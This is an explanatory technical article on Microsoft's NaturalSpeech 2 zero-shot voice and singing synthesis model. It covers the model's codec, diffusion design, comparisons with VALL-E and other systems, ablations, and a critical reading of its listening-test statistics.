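# Microsoft's NaturalSpeech 2: zero-shot voice and singing synthesis, and why it stayed unreleased

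## Voice cloning from a short recording before NaturalSpeech 2

NaturalSpeech 2 is a text-to-speech (TTS) model, which turns written text into spoken audio. Given a few seconds of a person's recorded speech, it reads new text aloud in that person's voice, and it can also sing in that voice if given the melody and timing. It comes from Microsoft Research Asia and Microsoft Azure Speech, the company's commercial speech service, and from *Speech Research*, the project page of a team that Xu Tan led.

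Shen, Ju and colleagues (2023) posted the first version of their paper, *NaturalSpeech 2*, on 18 April 2023, a second on 4 May and a third on 30 May. By then they had extended the model to voice conversion (making one person's recording sound like someone else) and to cleaning up noisy speech. The conference version, Shen, Ju and colleagues (2024), appeared at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Its title page lists Zhejiang University and the University of Science and Technology of China alongside the two Microsoft groups, whereas the May 2023 preprint named only Microsoft.

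### Basic concepts

Voice cloning has no single agreed meaning. In their survey *Voice Cloning*, Azzuni and El Saddik (2025) propose defining it as replicating a specific person's voice with a TTS system. The older method is speaker adaptation, in which engineers train a finished TTS model further on recordings of the target speaker. Zero-shot synthesis needs no further training. The model copies the voice of a speaker absent from its training data, using a short clip supplied at the time of use. This clip, called the speech prompt, lasts three seconds in most of the experiments below.

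A convincing clone has to copy both prosody and timbre. Prosody is the pitch, timing and rhythm of speech. Timbre is the quality that makes two people sound different even when they read a sentence at the same pitch and pace.

Most recent systems work on sound compressed by a neural audio codec, a network that can also rebuild the sound from its compressed form. The codec cuts the sound into short frames, typically several dozen a second, and describes each frame with a latent vector, which is a list of numbers. Many codecs then replace each vector with a token, which is the number of the closest entry in a codebook, a fixed list of vectors learned in training. This rounding, called quantization, loses some detail.

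A model must then generate the compressed speech from text. An autoregressive model produces a sequence one item at a time, each depending on the ones before it, much as a chatbot writes a sentence. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in repeated steps. NaturalSpeech 2 uses a diffusion model to generate all the frames of an utterance together.

### The first NaturalSpeech and the move to many voices

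NaturalSpeech 2 followed a May 2022 model, *NaturalSpeech*, for which Tan, Chen and colleagues (2022) claimed human-level quality. They defined a system as reaching that level on a given test set if listeners' scores for its speech show no statistically significant difference from their scores for the matching human recordings.

In their test, native speakers hear two versions of a sentence side by side and score one against the other from −3 to +3. The average is the comparative mean opinion score, or CMOS. Tan and colleagues preferred it to the usual method, in which judges rate each clip by itself from 1 to 5, because isolated ratings hide small differences. For example, an older system called VITS scored 4.49 in isolation, against 4.52 for the human recordings, a gap that could easily be chance. When the two were compared side by side, VITS scored 0.19 below the recordings, which was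 clearly significant.

NaturalSpeech scored 0.01 below the human recordings, a difference that was far from significant. The judges had excluded human recordings with a strange rhythm, which made the comparison harder for the model. With those included, it scored 0.09 above the human recordings.

All of this work used one voice, from *The LJ Speech Dataset*, which contains about 24 hours of Linda Johnson reading seven non-fiction books for the audiobook project LibriVox. Shen and colleagues describe it as a recording-studio dataset, but according to *WaveGlow* (2018), an earlier speech-synthesis paper that used the same clips, Johnson recorded them at home on a MacBook Pro's built-in microphone. The originals were also MP3 files, so compression may have affected the sound. Matching these recordings was a real result, but it meant matching good home audio.

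Tan and colleagues named expressive voices, long audiobooks and singing as their next goals. A year later, Shen and colleagues treated the quality of a single voice as largely solved and turned to diversity, since one reader cannot supply the range of accents, styles and speaking habits that people have. They trained on a large corpus with thousands of speakers, and they describe the ability to imitate a speaker outside that corpus as a by-product of the training. Another Microsoft group had already tried the same approach.

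### How VALL-E clones a voice

*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced VALL-E in January 2023. The paper compares it with earlier zero-shot systems, many of which relied on a speaker encoder, a separate network that reduces the clip to a compact summary of the voice and passes it to the TTS model. The results got noticeably worse for speakers outside the training data. Wang and colleagues attributed this to a lack of data, since existing systems had trained on at most 600 hours of speech. They trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks from around 7,000 speakers. The corpus had no transcripts, so they generated them with a speech recogniser, which introduced some errors.

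With VALL-E, Wang and colleagues also changed the task to continuing a string of tokens, as a language model does with text. Raw audio suits this poorly because each second holds more than ten thousand samples and each sample can take 65,536 values. They therefore used an existing codec, EnCodec, to convert the audio into 75 frames a second, with eight tokens per frame.

The eight tokens come from a residual vector quantizer (RVQ), a chain of codebooks. The first codebook supplies the entry nearest to the frame's vector. The second encodes the error left by the first, the third encodes the error that remains, and so on. Early tokens therefore carry the broad properties of the sound, including whose voice it is, while later ones add fine acoustic detail. Ten seconds of speech becomes a grid of 750 frames by 8 codebooks, or 6,000 tokens.

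To clone a voice, the user supplies a three-second recording, its transcript and the new text to be spoken. VALL-E converts both texts to phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, and joins them end to end. EnCodec turns the recording into 225 frames of tokens. An autoregressive model then receives the phonemes, followed by the recording's tokens from the first codebook only, and continues the sequence as though the person had kept talking. It adds one token per frame until it produces a stop marker. It draws each token at random from the probabilities it assigns, because searching for the most likely sequence could trap it in an endless loop. Two runs on the same text therefore give different readings.

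At this point there is a coarse version of the utterance with a fixed length. A separate model fills in codebooks two to eight. It runs seven times, and each run predicts one codebook's tokens for every frame at once, using the phonemes, all eight layers of the recording and whatever layers are already complete. EnCodec's decoder turns the finished grid into sound. If x stands for the phonemes, P for the recording's tokens (P₁ for those from its first codebook), cⱼ for the new tokens from codebook j and C for the whole new grid, the model splits the probability like this:

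p(C | x, P) = p(c₁ | x, P₁) × p(c₂ | c₁, x, P) × … × p(c₈ | c₁, …, c₇, x, P)

The model generates only the first of the eight layers frame by frame. Wang and colleagues explain that people speak at very different speeds, which makes an utterance's length hard to predict in advance, and an autoregressive model can determine the length as it goes. Once the length is set, the model can generate all the frames within each of the other seven layers in parallel.

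An experiment with VALL-E showed that the recording determines the speaker's voice, while the phonemes determine the words. When the researchers withheld the recording from the autoregressive model, speaker similarity, which an automatic voice-verification system scores from −1 to 1, fell from 0.585 to 0.236. The word error rate, the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong when it transcribes the output, stayed at 5.9%. VALL-E scored 0.580 on similarity, compared with 0.337 for YourTTS, the strongest earlier system in their comparison. It also reproduced other features of the recording without being instructed to, such as the echo of the room and the anger in a speaker's voice.

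Azzuni and El Saddik class VALL-E as a neural codec language model, as do its creators. It is not a diffusion model, because nothing in its procedure removes noise step by step. The Decoder's *NaturalSpeech 2*, a news report on the later model, wrongly describes VALL-E as "also based on a diffusion model".

### Audio detail against sequence length

Shen and colleagues built NaturalSpeech 2 as an alternative to systems of this kind, which they argue face a trade-off between audio quality and reliability. If the codec uses one token per frame, the sequence is short enough for a language model to handle, but a single codebook entry describes the frame too crudely to preserve fine high-frequency detail. Using eight tokens per frame gives good audio but makes the sequence eight times as long, so an autoregressive model has more chances to make an error. Each error affects everything generated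 after it, and the listener hears skipped words, repeated words or speech that collapses altogether. To avoid this trade-off, they propose generating one continuous vector per frame with a diffusion model.

The codec half of the argument holds up in later measurements, at least for a given codec. *SemBridge* (2026), a paper on a newer speech model, includes a comparison of how well various codecs rebuild speech. The score is PESQ, a standard automatic measure of speech quality on which the untouched recording gets 4.64. A selection of the figures:

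| Codec | Output | Items per second | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | tokens | 600 | 2.77 |
| EnCodec | tokens | 150 | 1.56 |
| DAC | tokens | 400 | 4.01 |
| BiCodec | tokens | 50 | 2.51 |
| VoxCPM-VAE | continuous vectors | 25 | 3.23 |

The first row has the same rate as VALL-E's setting, eight tokens for each of 75 frames a second. EnCodec does much worse at a quarter of that rate. But DAC does far better than EnCodec with fewer tokens, and BiCodec comes close to it with a twelfth as many, so codec design matters a great deal, as well as token count. Continuous vectors do well for their rate, as Shen and colleagues would expect, but the rates are hard to compare directly because a vector holds many numbers and a token only one.

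The objection about length is weaker against VALL-E. A sequence becomes eight times longer only if the model lays all eight layers of tokens end to end, which VALL-E does not do. For ten seconds of speech, its autoregressive model takes 750 steps, as many as a codec with one token per frame would need at the same frame rate, and a second model produces the other 5,250 tokens in seven parallel passes. NaturalSpeech 2's codec, at 80 vectors a second, needs 800 vectors for the same clip. In 2023 Shen and colleagues wrote that extra quantizers multiply the length of the sequence. In the ICLR version of the paper, they added "if flattened" and acknowledged that VALL-E "tackles this problem" with its two models. They still objected that such pipelines are complicated and that mistakes in one stage carry over into the next.

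That objection has better support, much of it from VALL-E's creators. Wang and colleagues report that some words come out unclear, missing or duplicated, mainly because nothing forces the autoregressive model to follow the phonemes in order, so it can skip or repeat them. The full system had a word error rate of 5.9%, against 2.2% for real recordings. When they gave the parallel model the correct first-codebook tokens from real speech, the rate was 2.8%, so most of the added errors come from the autoregressive stage. They attribute the problem to poor alignment between text and sound, though, which a shorter sequence would not necessarily fix.

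Later work addressed both problems while still using tokens. *VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) groups the tokens of neighbouring frames so that the autoregressive model handles several frames in one step. It also switches its sampling method when tokens keep repeating, which stops the endless loops. Newer codecs also produce fewer tokens. The one in *Scaling Speech Tokenizers with Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) runs at 12.5 tokens a second, so ten seconds of speech takes 125 autoregressive steps, compared with 750 in VALL-E.

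Chen and colleagues criticized fully parallel systems, among which they include NaturalSpeech 2. Many of these systems need training data that matches text to audio frame by frame, and the software that does the matching makes mistakes. The systems also fix the duration of each sound before generating any audio, which Chen and colleagues think narrows the range of possible readings and makes the prosody worse and the speech less natural. Xu Tan, NaturalSpeech 2's corresponding author, co-wrote that criticism.

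The disagreement was still unresolved in 2026. *CtrlSpeech* (2026) repeats the argument for continuous vectors almost unchanged, citing the information lost in quantization and the errors that accumulate across stages. *Phoenix TTS* (2026) sorts current zero-shot systems into token-based language models, continuous models that use diffusion or the closely related flow matching, and hybrids. In the hybrids, a language model handles the words and prosody, and a continuous decoder produces the fine acoustic detail.

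## How NaturalSpeech 2 turns text and a voice sample into speech

Suppose a user gives NaturalSpeech 2 three seconds of a woman's voice and asks for the sentence "The ship sailed at noon" in that voice. One network represents the sounds in the text, two more set their timing and pitch, and a fourth represents the recording. A diffusion model then generates the new speech in compressed form, and a codec turns it into audio. Shen and colleagues round the size of the whole system to 400 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Their detailed breakdown adds up to 435 million:

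| Part | Job | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Codec | converts audio to vectors and back | 27 |
| Phoneme encoder | represents the text | 72 |
| Duration predictor | sets the length of each sound | 34 |
| Pitch predictor | sets the pitch of each frame | 50 |
| Prompt encoder | represents the voice sample | 69 |
| Diffusion model | generates the vectors of the new speech | 183 |

### The codec

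The codec follows the design of *SoundStream* (Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues, 2021), which compresses speech, music and other audio. The codec's encoder takes audio with 16,000 samples a second and converts every 200 samples into a vector of 256 numbers. Each vector covers 12.5 milliseconds, so the woman's recording becomes 240 vectors.

A residual vector quantizer then replaces each vector with a close approximation. It has 16 codebooks, against eight in VALL-E's codec, and each holds 1,024 entries. If e₁ is the entry from the first codebook, e₂ the entry from the second and so on, the vector for a frame is their sum:

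z = e₁ + e₂ + … + e₁₆

Picking one of 1,024 entries takes ten bits, so the 16 picks for each frame take 160 bits. A single codebook with the same precision would need 2¹⁶⁰ entries. Zeghidour and colleagues had already found a codebook of 2⁸⁰ entries unfeasible, so they chained small ones together.

The codes for ten seconds of speech would make 12,800 tokens if laid end to end. The diffusion model works on the sums instead, so its sequence has only 800 vectors. But each vector has 256 numbers, so the sequence holds 204,800 in total, more than the 160,000 samples in the original audio. This is acceptable because, as Shen and colleagues point out, their task is synthesis and doesn't need a low bitrate.

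Microsoft's researchers call these vectors continuous, although strictly each one is a sum of entries from fixed lists. They acknowledge that an ordinary autoencoder without quantizers would give truly continuous vectors, but they kept the quantizers for two reasons. The first is storage. Sixteen codes take 20 bytes per frame, while 256 numbers at ordinary 32-bit precision take 1,024 bytes. For the 44,000 hours of training audio, that is about 250 gigabytes instead of 13 terabytes. The second reason is that the codes give the diffusion model an extra target to learn from, described below.

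### Timing and pitch

Software first converts the sentence into phonemes. The phoneme encoder, a six-layer Transformer (the type of network behind most language models), produces one vector per phoneme. The duration predictor then estimates how many frames each phoneme should last, and the system repeats the phoneme's vector that many times.

This method comes from *FastSpeech* (Ren, Qin and colleagues, 2019), which Xu Tan co-wrote. In the paper's example, four phonemes with durations of 2, 2, 3 and 1 frames expand to eight frames. For the word "ship", the predictor might assign 10 frames to "sh", 6 to the vowel and 8 to "p", a total of 24 frames, or 0.3 seconds.

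Fixing the durations in advance guards against the skipped and repeated words that autoregressive systems can produce, because every phoneme gets its frames in order. Popov, Vovk and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-TTS*, an earlier diffusion-based system, state that the mapping from frames to phonemes must never run backwards or leave out a phoneme. This guarantees that the diffusion model receives every phoneme in the right order, but the model can still pronounce one badly.

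The pitch predictor adds a pitch value for each frame. The stretched phoneme vectors and the pitch values together form the condition, c, which specifies for the diffusion model which sound belongs in each frame and at what pitch.

Shen and colleagues needed the true durations and pitch of every recording to train the two predictors. They used an in-house Microsoft tool to align the phonemes with the audio and a public program, PyWorld, to extract the pitch. The diffusion model receives these true values during training and the predicted ones in normal use. A user can also supply the values directly, which is how the model sings.

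Each predictor outputs a single estimate for a given text and voice sample, so repeated runs should have the same timing. Chen and colleagues criticized this kind of restriction.

### Generating speech from noise

The diffusion model learns by restoring speech that has been mixed with noise. Let z(0) be the clean vectors of a training recording and z(t) the same vectors after noise has built up until time t, which runs from 0 to 1. The noising follows this equation:

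dz(t) = −½ β(t) z(t) dt + √β(t) dw(t)

The first term shrinks the signal slightly at every instant. The second adds a little random noise, where w is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. The noise schedule β(t) controls the speed and rises in a straight line from 0.05 to 20, the same values that Popov and colleagues used. Solving the equation gives the noisy vectors at any time in a single step:

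z(t) = a(t) z(0) + √(1 − a(t)²) ε, where a(t) = exp(−0.025t − 4.9875t²)

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise and a(t) is the share of the original signal's amplitude that remains. That share is 95% at t = 0.1, 28% at t = 0.5 and 0.7% at t = 1. At t = 1 the recording is practically pure noise.

Generation runs the process in the other direction. For this the model needs the score, which is the direction in which a small change to the noisy vectors would make them most rapidly more probable. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), provides an equation for the return journey with no random term:

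dz(t) = −½ [z(t) + score] β(t) dt

Popov and colleagues also tried a version that adds fresh noise along the way. The two versions performed equally well with small steps, but the one without the added noise sounded much better with large steps.

The network inside NaturalSpeech 2's diffusion model has 40 layers in the style of WaveNet, an early neural speech generator. It receives the noisy vectors, the time t and the condition c. It could output the score directly, but Shen and colleagues got better speech by having it output ẑ, an estimate of the clean vectors. The score then follows from the estimate:

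score ≈ [a(t) ẑ − z(t)] / [1 − a(t)²]

Training minimizes a loss with three terms:

L = ‖ẑ − z(0)‖² + ‖estimated score − true score‖² + 0.1 × L(RVQ)

The first term is the squared error in the clean vectors, and the second is the squared error in the score. For a known recording, the formula above gives the true score when z(0) replaces ẑ, so the second term equals the first multiplied by [a(t) / (1 − a(t)²)]². This multiplier is about 91 at t = 0.1 and 0.1 at t = 0.5. The second term therefore mostly penalizes errors made when little noise is left, which is when the fine detail of the speech takes shape.

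The third term is new in this paper and uses the codebooks. It treats each codebook as a multiple-choice question with 1,024 possible answers. For codebook j, the calculation subtracts the correct entries of all earlier codebooks from ẑ and measures the distance dₖ from what remains to each entry k. It turns the distances into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(−dₖ) / [exp(−d₁) + … + exp(−d₁₀₂₄)]

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct entry, so it falls as the estimate moves closer to that entry relative to the others. The main text describes L(RVQ) as the mean over the 16 codebooks, but the appendix gives a sum, which would give the term 16 times the weight, so it is unclear which version to use when rebuilding the system.

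To speak the sentence about the ship, the system draws random noise for every frame and moves from t = 1 back to t = 0 in 150 equal steps. At each step, the network estimates the clean vectors for the whole sentence, and the system uses that estimate in the equation to move the noisy vectors a short way. This is Euler's method, the simplest way to solve such an equation numerically. The system then rounds the result to the codebooks' entries, and the codec's decoder turns it into a waveform.

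NaturalSpeech 2 follows Grad-TTS in starting with slightly weaker noise than the theory calls for, dividing the standard deviation by 1.2. But Grad-TTS centres the noise on a rough version of the speech computed from the text, while NaturalSpeech 2 centres it on zero. When Popov and colleagues compared the two approaches in Grad-TTS, listeners preferred ten steps from the rough version to 50 steps from zero-centred noise, by 60% to 34%. Starting from zero-centred noise may be one reason why NaturalSpeech 2 uses as many as 150 steps.

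### Copying the voice from the prompt

The output also has to sound like the woman in the recording. Shen and colleagues train the model to match a voice by cutting a random segment out of each training clip. The segment serves as the speech prompt, and the diffusion model has to generate the rest of the clip. Since both pieces come from the same recording, the prompt is a reliable guide to the voice and manner of the missing speech. In use, the woman's recording serves as the prompt. Unlike VALL-E, the model does not need a transcript of it.

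The prompt encoder, another six-layer Transformer, processes the recording's 240 vectors. The duration and pitch predictors use all of its output through attention, a weighted average of a sequence that gives the most relevant items the most weight. Their predictions can therefore reflect the speaker's pace and pitch.

The diffusion model has more restricted access to the encoder's output. A set of 32 query vectors, which start out random and are learned in training, condenses that output into 32 vectors, and the diffusion model receives only this summary. At every third layer, the model applies attention to the summary and uses the result to rescale and shift the layer's values. Shen and colleagues added this bottleneck because direct access exposed too much detail and misled the generation. The network probably relied on incidental features of the prompt, which in training comes from the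 same clip it has to complete.

### What happens without each part

The ICLR paper reports ablations, experiments in which researchers retrain a system without one of its parts. A negative CMOS means listeners preferred the full system.

| Version | CMOS | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.00 | 2.01% |
| No prompt in the diffusion model | training did not converge | – |
| No prompt in the duration and pitch predictors | −0.45 | 2.23% |
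| No codebook loss | −0.25 | 3.03% |
| No 32-vector summary | −0.13 | 2.65% |

The model's failure to converge in training without a diffusion prompt is the most dramatic result and the hardest to interpret. A diffusion model can in principle learn to produce many voices for the same text, so a missing prompt should not by itself prevent convergence. Shen and colleagues do not explain the failure.

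Removing the prompt from the predictors reduced naturalness the most. It added few word errors, but the prosody was poor. The gap in average pitch between the output and the prompt roughly doubled, from 10.1 to 21.7, while the correlation between the output's pitch and that of a real recording of the same sentence barely changed, from 0.81 to 0.80. It seems the model can work out much of a sentence's rise and fall from the text, but needs the prompt to find the speaker's usual pitch.

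Removing the codebook loss reduced intelligibility the most. The word error rate rose by half even though the predictors still fixed the timing in advance, so fixed timing does not account for all of the system's reliability. The evidence for the 32-vector summary is weaker, because a CMOS difference of 0.13 is small and the paper gives no margins of error for these scores.

These experiments support the details of the design. But none of them replaces the vectors with tokens, or the diffusion model with an autoregressive one, so they don't test the choice Shen and colleagues argue for most strongly.

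### Training data and hardware

Shen and colleagues trained NaturalSpeech 2 on the English part of Multilingual LibriSpeech, a public corpus that *MLS* (2020) introduced. The corpus consists of LibriVox audiobooks, which were also the source of the single voice used to train the first NaturalSpeech. They used 44,000 hours of speech from 5,490 speakers (2,742 male and 2,748 female). VALL-E's training data had more hours and more speakers, but the NaturalSpeech 2 recordings came with transcripts.

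The audiobook readers in the corpus mostly speak clearly and fluently, so Shen and colleagues expect worse results with casual everyday speech. They add that even this many speakers cannot cover everyone's voice.

Shen and colleagues trained the codec first, for 440,000 steps on eight Nvidia V100 graphics processors with 16 gigabytes of memory each. They trained the rest of the system for 300,000 steps on 16 V100s with 32 gigabytes each. Each of these 16 processors handled 6,000 frames per step, so together they covered 20 minutes of speech per step. The full run covered about 100,000 hours, or a little over two passes through the corpus. In the 2023 preprint, the researchers wrote that the model was "still underfitting" and would improve with longer training, so the published results probably understate what the design could do.

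### Giving an existing recording a new voice

The same trained model can also perform voice conversion. This is difficult because each codec vector mixes the speaker's timbre with everything else in the frame, so the timbre can't be swapped on its own.

Shen and colleagues solved this with an idea from image generation. In *Diffusion Autoencoders*, Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021) ran a diffusion model backwards, from a finished picture to the noise that would produce it. Because the process has no random steps, running it forwards again rebuilds the picture almost exactly. Their model also received a compact description of the picture's main content, so the noise only had to encode the rest. Changing the noise but keeping the description altered only small details such as hair and skin, while changing the description produced a different person.

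NaturalSpeech 2 treats speech in a similar way. It first runs the generation equation in reverse on the source recording, from t = 0 to t = 1. The result looks like noise but retains information about the recording. The model then runs the equation forward from this result to generate speech, with the new speaker's clip as the prompt. The phonemes and their durations come from the source recording, so the words and timing stay the same. The pitch comes from the pitch predictor, presumably because the original pitch might not suit the new voice.

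Removing background noise works the same way. The reverse run uses a prompt with the same background noise as the source, and the forward run uses a clean prompt. In this case, the model also keeps the original pitch.

Shen and colleagues report that converted speech keeps a prosody similar to the source's and takes on the prompt's timbre. They support this with audio examples but no listening test or similarity score, so it is unclear how often the conversion succeeds. The successor model, *NaturalSpeech 3* (2024), replaces the codec with one that separates timbre, prosody, content and acoustic detail from the start, and uses diffusion to generate each attribute in turn.

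## What the tests of speech and singing showed

Shen and colleagues tested NaturalSpeech 2 on speakers from two public collections of English speech, none of whom appeared in its training data. The LibriSpeech test set contains audiobook readings by 40 people, so it closely resembles the training data. VCTK has 108 speakers. For each test sentence, the model received the text and a clip from a different recording by the same speaker, three seconds long in the main tests. The ICLR paper gives these results, with LibriSpeech first and VCTK second in each pair:

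| System | Naturalness (CMOS) | Similarity (SMOS) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | +0.04 / −0.21 | 4.27 / 4.05 | 1.94% / 9.49% |
| NaturalSpeech 2 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 4.06 / 3.62 | 2.01% / 6.72% |
| VALL-E (rebuilt) | −0.29 / −0.31 | 3.92 / 3.50 | 5.72% / 14.68% |
| FoundationTTS (rebuilt) | −0.32 / −0.39 | 3.81 / 3.42 | 4.63% / 12.55% |
| FastSpeech 2 (adapted) | −0.53 / −0.64 | 3.45 / 3.22 | 2.10% / 8.26% |
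| YourTTS | −0.65 / −0.58 | 3.31 / 3.39 | 7.10% / 14.80% |

A negative CMOS again means listeners preferred NaturalSpeech 2. SMOS, the similarity mean opinion score, is listeners' rating of how much a clip sounds like the speaker in the prompt. YourTTS had an advantage on VCTK because its training data included 97 of the 108 speakers, but NaturalSpeech 2 still did better.

### Naturalness

Twelve native speakers judged how natural the speech sounded. On LibriSpeech they rated the human recordings 0.04 higher than the synthetic speech, which Shen and colleagues consider a tie. On VCTK they rated the synthetic speech 0.21 higher. Synthetic speech can't be more human than a real person's, so the judges were probably responding to some other quality. Shen and colleagues suspect that VCTK's recordings are noisy, and a model trained on fluent audiobook readers may sound cleaner and more practised.

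The test used only 20 utterances, so if each judge heard each pair once, a comparison rests on at most 240 judgements. The paper gives no margins of error for CMOS, but a later listening test suggests their likely size. In *TTSDS2*, Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025) collected CMOS ratings from 200 listeners, or very roughly 170 comparisons per system, and most of their 95% margins were around ±0.2. If NaturalSpeech 2's margins were similar, the 0.04 gap is indistinguishable from zero, the VCTK result is borderline, and the leads of about 0.3 over VALL-E are probably real.

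Tan and colleagues had required a significance test to establish human-level quality. Shen and colleagues reported no such test, so their finding of parity on LibriSpeech is less rigorous.

The judges also heard selected output. Shen and colleagues generated several versions of an utterance from different starting noise and used a speech-scoring model to filter them. They don't say how many versions they generated or whether they filtered the competing systems' output in the same way. The scores therefore apply to NaturalSpeech 2's filtered output, and a user who took the first result might hear something worse.

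### Was the VALL-E comparison fair?

VALL-E was not publicly available, so Shen and colleagues rebuilt it with help from third-party code. They gave it the same codec and training data as NaturalSpeech 2 and scaled it to about the same size. This comparison is the paper's closest to a direct test of tokens against vectors, although the two models also use different methods of generation. The shared codec may have put VALL-E at a disadvantage, since that codec has twice as many codebooks as VALL-E's own.

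Two checks suggest that the rebuild of VALL-E was reasonable. Its word error rate on LibriSpeech was 5.72%, close to the 5.9% that Wang and colleagues reported for the original. Shen and colleagues also downloaded 16 clips from VALL-E's demo page, eight each from LibriSpeech and VCTK, and had judges compare them with NaturalSpeech 2's versions. The original VALL-E scored −0.27 on LibriSpeech and −0.34 on VCTK, almost the same as the rebuild's scores. Sixteen clips is a small sample, but developers usually put good examples on a demo page, so the choice probably didn't hurt VALL-E.

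The evidence on voice similarity is less reassuring. In *NaturalSpeech 3*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (a team that included Shen) also rebuilt VALL-E. Their version scored 0.51 on an automatic measure of similarity, compared with 0.62 for NaturalSpeech 2. VALL-E's own paper reported 0.58, which would cut NaturalSpeech 2's lead from 0.11 to 0.04. The two VALL-E figures come from different test sentences, so the gap between them is only a warning sign.

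The closest rival in the ICLR paper was Meta's Voicebox, which generates speech in parallel with flow matching and scored only 0.11 below NaturalSpeech 2. That comparison used eight demo clips, too few to show which system was better.

FastSpeech 2 is the most informative of the weaker systems. Shen and colleagues adapted it to accept a speech prompt and to predict the same codec vectors as NaturalSpeech 2, but without diffusion. It made almost as few word errors on LibriSpeech as NaturalSpeech 2 but sounded much less natural and less like the speaker. The fixed durations that both systems use probably explain most of their reliability. The diffusion model seems to mainly improve speech quality and likeness to the speaker.

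### How closely the voices matched

Six judges rated similarity on ten utterances from each collection. Even a real recording doesn't get a perfect score, because the judges compare it with a different clip of the same person. NaturalSpeech 2 scored 4.06 on LibriSpeech, where the recordings scored 4.27, and 3.62 on VCTK, where the recordings scored 4.05.

Shen and colleagues describe NaturalSpeech 2 as "significantly better" than VALL-E in speaker similarity. On LibriSpeech it led by 0.14, and both scores have a 95% margin of ±0.11. If the two sets of ratings are independent, the margin for the difference is:

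√(0.11² + 0.11²) ≈ 0.16

The lead is therefore 0.14 ± 0.16, a range from −0.02 to 0.30. Because this range includes zero, the lead is just short of significant by the usual standard (p-value about 0.08). The VCTK lead of 0.12 ± 0.15 is not significant either. Averaging the two collections gives a significant lead of 0.13 ± 0.11.

This result assumes that the two systems' ratings were independent. If the same judges rated the same sentences for both systems, the ratings were probably correlated, and a correlation of about 0.2 would be enough to make the LibriSpeech lead significant. But with only six judges and ten sentences, one unusual judge or voice could shift the averages, and the published margins of error may not account for that. NaturalSpeech 2 probably matched voices slightly better than the rebuilt VALL-E, though the published figures don't establish this for either collection alone.

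By the same calculation, the shortfall against real recordings is clear: 0.21 ± 0.15 on LibriSpeech and 0.43 ± 0.16 on VCTK.

The similarity scores also changed a good deal between versions of the paper, even for the human recordings. Shen and colleagues published these figures, again with LibriSpeech first:

| Version | Human recordings | NaturalSpeech 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier 2023 preprint | 3.55 / 3.63 | 3.29 / 3.16 |
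| Preprint of 30 May 2023 | 3.33 / 3.86 | 3.28 / 3.20 |
| ICLR 2024 | 4.27 / 4.05 | 4.06 / 3.62 |

The similarity score for real speech rose between the May 2023 version of the paper and the conference version, probably because a new round of testing used different judges, clips or instructions. Minixhofer and colleagues warn that listening scores from separate studies can't be compared for this reason. The gap between recordings and model within a single test is safer to use, but it also changed across the three versions, from 0.26 to 0.05 to 0.21 on LibriSpeech. NaturalSpeech 2 scored below the recordings in all three.

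Software measurements of prosody were mixed. Shen and colleagues write that NaturalSpeech 2 copies the prompt's prosody "much better" than the other systems. But on LibriSpeech, its average pitch differed from the prompt's by 10.1, against 10.2 for VALL-E, and VALL-E came slightly closer on the average length of sounds. NaturalSpeech 2's pitch followed the speaker's real recording of the same sentence more closely, with a correlation of 0.81 against VALL-E's 0.73.

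A longer prompt helped, though unevenly. Lengthening it from three seconds to five cut the pitch gap on LibriSpeech from 10.1 to 7.0, but extending it to ten seconds brought almost no further improvement. On VCTK, the gap rose from 13.3 to 14.5 at five seconds, then fell to 10.3 at ten.

### Word errors and difficult sentences

Shen and colleagues measured word error rates on 600 utterances from LibriSpeech and 540 from VCTK. On LibriSpeech, NaturalSpeech 2's error rate was within 0.07 percentage points of the rate for the original recordings. On VCTK it was lower, at 6.72% compared with 9.49% for the recordings.

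NaturalSpeech 2's output may suit the speech recogniser better than VCTK's real speakers do, because both systems learned from audiobooks, including LibriSpeech in the recogniser's case. The VCTK figure therefore doesn't show that the model reads more accurately than people do. A low error rate is also a poor guide to how speech sounds. Minixhofer and colleagues found only weak correlations between word error rates and listeners' ratings of 20 systems.

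Shen and colleagues also tested NaturalSpeech 2 on 50 sentences from FastSpeech, collected to make TTS systems fail. They include single letters, file paths, web addresses spelled out character by character, and strings such as "22222222 hello 22222222". NaturalSpeech 2 skipped or repeated no words in any of them. VALL-E made errors in 25, skipping words in 22 and repeating words in eight. FoundationTTS, which, like VALL-E, generates tokens one at a time, made errors in 16.

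NaturalSpeech 2 made no errors on the 50 test sentences. This is its clearest advantage in the paper, but the original FastSpeech and the first NaturalSpeech, which both generate speech in parallel, also made none. With so few sentences, a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6% on similar text.

### Speed

The real-time factor is the computing time needed for each second of audio. On one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, NaturalSpeech 2 had a factor of 0.366, so ten seconds of speech took 3.7 seconds. The rebuilt VALL-E, with a factor of 4.52, would take 45 seconds, about 12 times as long. FastSpeech 2 needed a tenth of a second for the same amount of speech.

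Most of NaturalSpeech 2's time goes on its 150 denoising steps, and Shen and colleagues found that it could manage with fewer:

| Steps | Real-time factor | CMOS |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.366 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.244 | −0.02 |
| 50 | 0.124 | −0.08 |
| 20 | 0.050 | −0.21 |

Using 50 steps instead of 150 made the model three times as fast, with a small loss of quality. With 20 steps, its quality score was still higher than VALL-E's −0.29. The quality filter slows synthesis because the model has to make extra versions. At 150 steps, making three versions one after another would bring the real-time factor to about 1.1, which is slower than real time. The published speeds appear to cover a single version.

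### Singing in a borrowed voice

For singing, Shen and colleagues collected songs and their lyrics from the web. They used software to strip out the instruments and backing vocals, and a speech recogniser to discard clips that didn't match their lyrics. About 30 hours remained, less than a thousandth of the 44,000 hours of speech. They mixed the songs with the speech in training and repeated the songs more often to compensate. This worked better than further training a finished speech model on songs alone.

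To make the model sing, Shen and colleagues gave it lyrics, a sample of the voice to imitate, and the pitch and duration of every sound in another singer's performance. The pitch track has a value for every 12.5 milliseconds, which is fine enough to carry over much of the original singer's vibrato and slides. The phrasing in these clips may well come from that singer rather than the model.

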